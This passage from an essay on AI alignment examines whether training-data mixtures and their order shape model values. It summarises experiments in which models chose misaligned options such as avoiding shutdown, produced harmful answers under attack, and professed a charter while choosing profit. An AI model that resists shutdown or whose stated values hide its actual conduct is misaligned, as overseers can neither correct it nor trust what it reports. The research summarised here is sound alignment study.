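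Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ greatly, and think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so genes for being a real friend may have been the most compact way to build someone who looks like a good friend. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it has less need to produce a real friend to get the same appearance. This argument is plausible but speculative. It also means that we can infer less about AI from the human case, in either direction.

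*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* prefers the comparison with breeding and draws a more hopeful lesson from dogs. People bred dogs to behave well around humans, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprompted. The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might still replace humanity with owners it liked better, so good behaviour under present conditions would not guarantee good behaviour from a superintelligent dog either.

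### Two readings of a changing mixture

A changing mixture could undermine the contrast between the training target and the outcome. Yudkowsky compares humans with "this one thing", but a language model with a late phase has been trained on at least two population losses. Habits that don't fit the last loss may fit an earlier one. For example, a model might answer a question with another question because that was a good prediction for web pages, although the late instruction data favoured direct answers. Someone who compared the model only with its final objective could mistake this leftover habit for a goal that training had never favoured.

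This is a good reason to check a model against every phase of training, but it doesn't remove the contrast. Having several targets matters to the argument only if the outcome matches one of them. Someone who prefers a calorie-free sweetener to sugar is not maximising fitness in any environment our ancestors lived in, wet or dry. A model that seeks red things gets the wrong result whether its developers wanted doors throughout or doors first and windows later.

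The loss formula doesn't favour any behaviour until someone supplies the data, even though treating it as the objective would keep the target single. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "single, unified objective" but concede in a footnote that natural selection is not particularly simple or unified. They also attribute our contradictory urges to a thousand pressures acting at once, so their explanation of messy human motives depends on there having been many targets.

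This suggests the other reading, that having several targets that change during training makes the model's dispositions harder to predict. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, similarly paraphrases the book's central argument as saying that knowing what a mind was trained on tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. If the order of the data also matters, even a complete list of the data is not enough to predict those dispositions.

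The order of training data can matter, as it did for GSM8K scores. But developers know the order they used, and Bergsma and colleagues could predict from the learning-rate schedule which batches a model would fit best. In the simulations with logic circuits, changing goals made the result more orderly by producing separate modules. A forecast must take a shifting target into account, but experiments are needed to show whether the shift makes forecasts worse.

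Most changes of mixture have no obvious bearing on values. Next-token loss rewards a model for predicting text, so extra mathematics makes it better at predicting mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a model trained on text about good behaviour can learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk. The difference between predicting behaviour and exhibiting it is smaller when developers use the model's predictions as the words and actions of an assistant. Text about how AI systems behave may then affect what the assistant does.

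### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion in mid-training, which raised the learning rate again. For some models, the researchers added synthetic stories, articles and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens in each phase, or 5.5 billion in total. The AI behaved well in one version of these documents and badly in the other. For another model, a filter removed most discussion of AI, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data.

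The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered similar situations to 2,671 of them but not the rest. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
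| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios. We can compare it with the formula for an ideal predictor, which treats mixture weights as prior probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to being in one of the synthetic documents. If the AI in those documents always behaves well, the drop from 45% to 9% requires

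$$0.45\,(1-p) = 0.09,\qquad p = 0.8$$

With a prior of 1%, this means the test prompts resemble the synthetic documents about 400 times as closely as the rest of the mixture, which is plausible for documents written about such scenarios. But the documents about bad behaviour made up the same share of the mixture and covered the same situations, so the formula predicts that they would raise the misaligned share to about 89%, and it rose to only 51%. A shift in the prior over sources therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the effect of such text is hard to predict from its share of the mixture alone.

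Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, first on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

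They also varied the timing, training some models on 500 million synthetic tokens only in mid-training and others on them afterwards, mixed with an equal amount of replay. Before post-training, later placement had the larger effect on both good and bad behaviour. After post-training, the share of misaligned choices was 13.2% when documents about good behaviour had appeared throughout, and 15.2% when they had come only at the very end. Late placement thus achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the text. Each configuration had one training run, so the 2-point difference may be due to chance. Late documents about bad behaviour led to a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

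The added text lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. It did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data.

### Safety data from the start or partway through

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied refusals of harmful requests. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs they also inserted a special tag into harmful text. Depending on the run, they introduced all this at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text before that point. A comparison model was trained only on safe text throughout.

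They measured how often attacks got the models to produce harmful answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started on the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning. After one pass of harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K, which can weaken safety training, the model that started at 20% was the safest.

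The ranking changed when a search procedure discarded possible answers likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. Starting at the beginning then usually worked best, although later starts gave more protection against automatically optimized attack prompts. Earlier starts also made it easier for a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations.

Starting earlier meant more safety data in total, so the experiment didn't vary timing alone. But more data can't explain why starting 20% of the way through the run beat starting at the beginning. The results are evidence for the second reading, because the best timing depended on how the developers used the finished model. They are weaker evidence about late phases, because even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens of training, or 40% of the run.

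Developers can also filter text out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, studies this as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that thorough filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics. The filter has to cover the late phase too, or curated papers and textbooks could teach the model what was filtered out earlier. But a model that is ignorant of a dangerous subject isn't necessarily disposed to behave well. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

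### Documents that describe intended behaviour

Some developers now train a model on documents that describe how the assistant should behave before they train it on examples of that behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for instance, uses documents about the rules of a written constitution, then example answers, then reinforcement learning. Developers hope the model will learn the principles and apply them in situations the examples don't cover.

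Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this hope on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about one motive, mixed with an equal amount of replay, and then put it through ordinary instruction tuning. Finally, they trained it on 8,192 examples of the task in which both motives led to the same choice.

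The documents determined how the model interpreted those ambiguous examples. When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell to 13% and profit-seeking to 46%.

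The result is less strange than the 2% figure makes it sound. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so they contained no evidence about which one to follow. The 2% all favored the same motive, and a good predictor should learn from that. Still, real post-training data contain mistakes and conflicting incentives, and these documents gave little protection against them.

The model's statements changed far less than its behavior, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. After the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter-trained model still knew the charter and still claimed in conversation to prefer rules to profit. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, a 26-billion-parameter model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then chose the cheaper crew.

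The documents' effect also generalised weakly to rules that had no examples in the final stage. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those rules in the documents with descriptions. They ran most configurations once, in an artificial setting, but a second test with an invented programming language gave similar results.

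### Is a late phase enough?

Text added late in pretraining is clearly enough to change what a base model predicts an AI will do. Tice and colleagues found that, after moderate post-training, it worked nearly as well as the same kind of text spread over the whole run. The results of Baines and colleagues suggest that later training can easily reverse the change if it contains even a few clear examples of the opposite behaviour. Late text is effective because it is recent, so the training that follows can override it.

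There is less evidence that early text leaves effects that late text can't remove. The clearer internal separation that Sam and colleagues found survived instruction tuning, but the training included no late phase designed to undo it. Adding good examples worked about as well with ordinary web text as with filtered text, so early exposure to pessimistic writing about AI seems to have done little lasting harm. A stronger test would fill early training with text about badly behaved AI, put text about well-behaved AI in the late phase, and compare the result with the reverse order after identical post-training. The published experiments don't include this comparison.

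A null result in a small model may not hold in a larger one. Baines and colleagues found that documents about the charter had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount they tried, but Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data. Commercial models also go through much more reinforcement learning than any model in these timing experiments. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents about a constitution improved behaviour in new situations and that the effects could persist through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear during training on reasoning.
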